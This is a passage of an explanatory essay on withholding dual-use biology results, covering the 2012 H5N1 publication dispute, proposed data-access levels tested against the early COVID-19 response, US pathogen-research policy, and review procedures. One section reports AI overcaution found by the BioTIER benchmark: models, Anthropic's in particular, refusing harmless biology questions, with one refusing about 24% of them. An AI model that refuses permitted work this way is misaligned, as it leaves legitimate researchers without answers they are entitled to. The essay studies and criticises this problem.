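The board's recommendation depended on a secure way to give the missing details to scientists and health authorities with a legitimate need, which officials said they would set up. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, reports that *Science* would cooperate only if there was a written plan for reaching every responsible scientist who asked. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* adds that a researcher named Steinbruner had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need such a system, but it still didn't have one.

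In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, including representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, to read the full and censored versions under tight security. They asked who would qualify for the details, who would run the system, and whether recipients around the world would keep the secret. They found no practical answer in the time available. They also noted that the methods were familiar, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out much of what was missing. The group preferred full publication, after a safety review and a plan for explaining the work to the public.

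American law was a further obstacle. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told WRVO (2012) that officials now said legal and security problems, including export controls, made it impossible to share the details with only some people. In the board's later and milder account, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), officials said they had not yet found a suitable mechanism but were still looking.

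IBBIS has since shown that a nonprofit can release sensitive data from a single paper to vetted applicants. The bird flu details would have been harder to release this way, because they were most useful to flu surveillance laboratories in many countries, some of which might have needed them quickly.

### Why the board reversed itself

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It read revised papers, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications.

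The majority reasoned that the revised papers did not seem to enable misuse in the near term, since the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also cited new, unpublished findings suggesting that the details could help surveillance, and thought that withholding them might damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper did enable misuse, and that surveillance was too weak to catch a dangerous strain before it spread. They also thought that watching for the laboratory mutations might distract people from more important natural ones.

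Board members also disagreed about how the second decision came about. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained in a letter that the meeting was one-sided. According to CTV News, he objected that the board had heard how valuable the details were for surveillance but not how well surveillance worked. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka attributes the decision to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. Kenneth Berns, another member, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work", because no agency was willing to distribute the details to those who needed them.

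The health secretary accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. *Science* waited for a decision from Dutch regulators (Medical Xpress, 2012) and published Fouchier's in June.

If Berns is right, the outcome is weaker evidence for the value of openness than it seems, because the board chose between full publication and a form of secrecy that would also have shut out the defenders. The majority still wanted authors to leave out anything that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. The majority and minority agreed that the government needed a way to share sensitive results, and that someone should review such work long before it reached a journal. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* quotes Osterholm's view that the decision had merely "kicked the can down the road". *Nature*'s editors, by contrast, said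 they would not consider removing key details or limiting access to selected readers in future. *Science* accepted limited access 13 years later, for Microsoft's paper on DNA screening.

### Data controls in January 2020

H5N1 had not started a pandemic, so officials had time to argue for months. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia asks how the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would have worked in a faster crisis. Turner admires the proposal but thinks its two strictest levels might have covered much of the early research on the COVID-19 virus, such as measurements of how well it entered human cells and evaded antibodies.

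Scientists openly shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus worked, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates. WHO did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March. Under the data levels, an expert panel would have had to lift the controls in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread and the panel might not yet have met.

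Bloomfield and colleagues planned an exception for outbreaks. Turner objects that this exception would be hardest to use in the first weeks, when the data matter most.

Jassi Pannu, one of the scheme's designers, made some points that bear on Turner's objection while discussing the COVID-19 vaccines in Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast released shortly before Turner's post. Designing the vaccine on a computer was very fast, while trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. A delay of a day or two in getting data might therefore have made little difference to when the vaccine became available, though a delay of several weeks would have mattered. Pannu also guessed that about 99% of biological data would stay open under the scheme, and that perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer produce data that would fall in the top two levels.

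Another of Pannu's points supports Turner's case. Vaccine designers knew which viral protein to target because of years of research on the original SARS virus. An exception that opened only data on the new virus would have left similar research on its relatives restricted. Pannu also notes that the researcher in China who released the genome did not ask the government's permission, so at least one crucial disclosure did not have to wait for approval.

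To meet Turner's objection, an exception would need a trigger that doesn't depend on anyone declaring a pandemic. The trigger might be a cluster of severe illness caused by an unfamiliar virus. Controls on data about the virus and its close relatives could then lift automatically unless a named official objected within, say, 48 hours. Even this trigger could come late, because doctors usually run the common tests first and look for something new only when those come back negative.

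False alarms are the main difficulty with an automatic trigger, since nobody can withdraw data once they are public. The exception could therefore work in two steps. Laboratories vetted before the outbreak would get the data at once, and everyone else would get them when health authorities confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. This would work only if vaccine companies and public health laboratories in many countries had already been vetted.

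### Refusals of ordinary biology

Biologists already meet one restriction in daily work, when chatbots such as Fable refuse their questions.

SecureBio designed its BioTIER benchmark to find where such refusals should stop (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has three sets of questions, grouped by how dangerous a useful answer might be.

| Set | Questions | What it covers, in general terms | Who should get an answer |
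|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | The few subjects with the highest risk | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people testing safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Methods with real scientific uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the questions in the last set, and the main exceptions were Anthropic's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the hazardous questions but also about 24% of the harmless ones. Most of its mistakes concerned harmless questions on subjects close to dangerous ones, so a virologist would run into them more often than a botanist. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

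The benchmark treats a refusal in the middle set as correct for a general user, because the model doesn't know who is asking. It therefore doesn't count the harm to a scientist with a legitimate reason to ask, who loses the answer unless the company offers a way to verify them. Marshall and colleagues say verification still faces problems, including shared passwords and the difficulty of confirming someone's intentions as well as their identity.

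Even a small error rate can affect many people when hazardous questions are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one biology question in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a filter stops 95% of hazardous questions and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 questions, it would stop 95 hazardous ones and about 2,000 harmless ones, so about 95% of its refusals would be of harmless questions.

Stricter safeguards don't always make a model less helpful with harmless questions. Between May and July 2026, the share of hazardous questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones barely changed. This suggests that developers can avoid some of the burden on legitimate research by separating hazardous questions from harmless ones more carefully. But the experts who wrote the questions had to judge which were hazardous, and other specialists might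 have judged differently.

BioTIER uses test questions, so it can't measure how many biologists gave up on a task or how much time they lost. Marshall and colleagues plan to study how refusals hinder real scientists. An AI company could help by publishing how often its models refuse verified researchers and how often a human reviewer overturns those refusals.

### Researchers in poorer countries

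Carter and Butchello's experts warned that vetting tends to favour scientists at well-known institutions. Marshall and colleagues list differences between countries' oversight systems as another obstacle to verified access.

The bird flu dispute shows why this could also hurt richer countries. In May 2011, a few months before the board saw the two papers, an agreement among WHO's members on sharing flu viruses took effect. Countries where dangerous strains appeared would send samples abroad, and the recipients would share the benefits. Gottron and Shea explain that some of these countries might have seen secret results as a breach of the agreement and sent fewer samples. Other countries would then have had less warning of a natural pandemic. The board's majority also feared that the United States would seem to be withholding health information from places where H5N1 was common.

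American laboratories generate most of the data that would fall in the higher data levels, according to Rozenshtein and colleagues, so rules made in Washington would decide much of what foreign scientists could use. Pannu's preferred arrangement, in which universities or research groups would run the secure computer systems to government standards, might soften this effect. If those systems also supplied computing power, researchers with modest budgets could do work that would be impossible with open files alone. But foreign applicants would need the same chance of approval as local ones.

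Most of this evidence consists of warnings by people who know the field. It gives good reason to expect unequal access but does not measure how many researchers restrictions would exclude.

### Who could decide

Six kinds of people could decide whether to withhold a result, a dataset or a model's answer. They differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, and what others can do if they decide badly.

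| Who decides | What they know | What might influence them | How someone could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The work itself, but seldom the security risks | Credit for publishing | There is often nobody to appeal to |
| Journals | The field, through their reviewers | Competition for important papers | Submit the paper elsewhere |
| AI companies | How a model behaves and how people use it | Sales, legal liability and reputation | Whatever process the company offers |
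| Funders | The plan, before the work begins | Wanting their own projects to succeed | Revise the plan or find another funder |
| Expert panels | Several fields, plus secret intelligence if they have clearance | Ties to the scientists they judge | A second hearing, if the rules allow one |
| Governments | Intelligence about actual threats | Security, diplomacy and fear of blame | An official review or the courts, where the law allows |

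Authors understand their experiments best but may miss what an attacker would see in them. Holtcamp cites the mousepox paper as an example, because its researchers and editors had no access to classified information about smallpox. Leaving the choice to authors also risks the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several groups decides for all of them.

Journals see research when it is nearly too late to contain it, and few were prepared to do so in 2012. Holtcamp describes a survey in which David Resnik and colleagues asked 400 life-science journals about dual-use research. Only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on it. A rejected author can also try another journal, possibly in a country with different rules. At the National Academies workshop in 2025, Valda Vinson said editors usually consult several experts in borderline cases, which helps with individual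 papers but doesn't give authors a consistent standard.

Companies can act fastest because they can change a filter without asking anyone. They also have the strongest commercial reasons to treat embarrassing information as if it were dangerous. Pannu told Axios that without expert guidance on which data are dangerous, some developers make their best guess about what to leave out of training.

An expert panel can combine knowledge that no other decision-maker has, but it depends on what officials show it, which was Osterholm's complaint. The bird flu authors got their second hearing because the government asked for one. They had no right to demand one. A government has more power than a panel, though less than people might expect. In 2005 American health officials asked a journal not to publish a paper about a possible attack on the milk supply, but the journal published it. Ron Atlas, a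 biologist who helped write an influential report on dual-use research, told Holtcamp that the United States can classify its own research but not anyone else's.

Funders are in the best position to act early. They can ask for a safer experiment before anyone has spent years on a dangerous one, and scientists have a strong reason to listen. But funders also have an interest in the work they have chosen to support, so someone outside the funding agency should check the hardest cases.

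### What American policy covers

The United States has mostly relied on funders. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) starts with a policy that the White House issued on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. Agencies had to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if the work might produce any of seven worrying effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. If the researchers couldn't reduce the risks enough, the agency could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask them to remove details from their papers.

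In 2013, a stricter framework for bird flu set seven conditions for funding experiments that would help the virus spread between mammals. For example, the virus had to be one that could arise naturally, the question had to matter to public health, and there had to be no safer way to answer it. The researchers also had to expect to share their findings widely. A proposal could therefore be rejected before the work began if its results would have to stay secret, which would avoid a dispute like the one over Fouchier's paper.

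Laboratory accidents led the government to pause funding for some of this research in 2014, and a broader review system replaced the pause in 2017. In May 2024 the White House combined the main policies into one. Epstein criticises the combined policy for dropping the condition that the virus could arise naturally. Without this condition, a laboratory might create a threat that would otherwise never have existed, in order to study how to stop it.

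In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Alex John London, who co-chaired the National Academies workshop that year, described the 2024 policy as rescinded. In March 2026 Nathan Labenz, host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, said that such gain-of-function research had largely lost its funding but remained legal, and that outsiders could see little of what private laboratories were doing.

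All the policy versions that Epstein reviews apply only to research that the government pays for. Covering private work would take new regulations under existing law or a new act of Congress. The policies also concern experiments on pathogens, so a company that trains an AI model on existing data could fall outside them. The proposed data levels would close part of this gap in coverage, because they would also bind private developers.

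### Reviewers, reasons and dates

Most biology research would never need a difficult decision about restriction. Holtcamp describes a screening of 3,444 annual progress reports to NIH, in which reviewers flagged 2.9%, or about 100, as possibly dual-use. In a second study, reviewers flagged 1.6% of 734 registration documents, about a dozen, and on closer inspection found none that someone could readily use to harm the public. If the first check is quick, it is practical to review the few hard cases carefully.

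*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, sets out such a procedure for an institution's own research. The lead scientist answers a few questions before submitting a proposal, and a project with no apparent hazard proceeds without delay. Other projects get a fuller assessment within eight weeks of starting, and everyone repeats the assessment at the end, once the findings are known. The institution's leaders and an independent review body check the answers. They score the likelihood and the impact of harm from 1 to 5 and use both scores to decide whether the project can go ahead, should leave out some details or, in rare cases, must stop.

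The scores look more exact than they are, since someone still has to guess how likely misuse is. The NSABB offered more concrete questions in November 2012, based on its experience with bird flu. It asked whether the research had produced a more dangerous strain, whether harm could come soon, whether countermeasures were lacking, and whether misuse would take little further information and only readily available skills. Its members had split 12 to 6 over the same paper, so clear questions won't always produce agreement, but they let an author see which point to contest.

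*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes something similar for AI safety research, with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes about information hazards. Having several levels matters because a panel that can choose only between publishing and withholding a paper may suppress all of it to keep one paragraph secret.

A good procedure would identify the people who made the decision. Anonymous reviewers are harder to pressure, but nobody can check them for conflicts of interest. The NSABB's members signed their explanation in 2012, which let readers see that the group included flu experts, lawyers and security specialists. If publishing reviewers' names would put them in danger, an appeals body could hold the names instead.

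Reviewers should also give written reasons, including those of anyone who disagreed. The NSABB's second report does this well and sets out the minority's case at some length. But Gottron and Shea point out that the board never said how much weight it gave each factor. Readers can't tell whether it would have kept the details secret if a secure way of sharing them had existed. The board could have explained this in one more sentence without revealing anything about the virus.

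Restrictions also need an end date, or at least a review date. Pannu and her co-authors want governments to reassess data controls regularly as the science changes. The NSABB suggested that it may sometimes be right to delay a result until countermeasures are widely available, which gives reviewers a definite condition to check. If reviewers had to justify renewing each restriction every year or two, restrictions that no longer protected anyone would be less likely to persist through neglect. The same review could also catch datasets that reviewers had cleared but that later AI models made more dangerous.

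Authors, database users and people whom an AI company has turned away would all need a way to appeal. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal and rule by a deadline, because a correct decision is of little use after a grant has expired. Bloomfield and colleagues include both protections in their plan for data. Users of commercial AI models have no comparable guarantee unless a company offers one or a law requires it.
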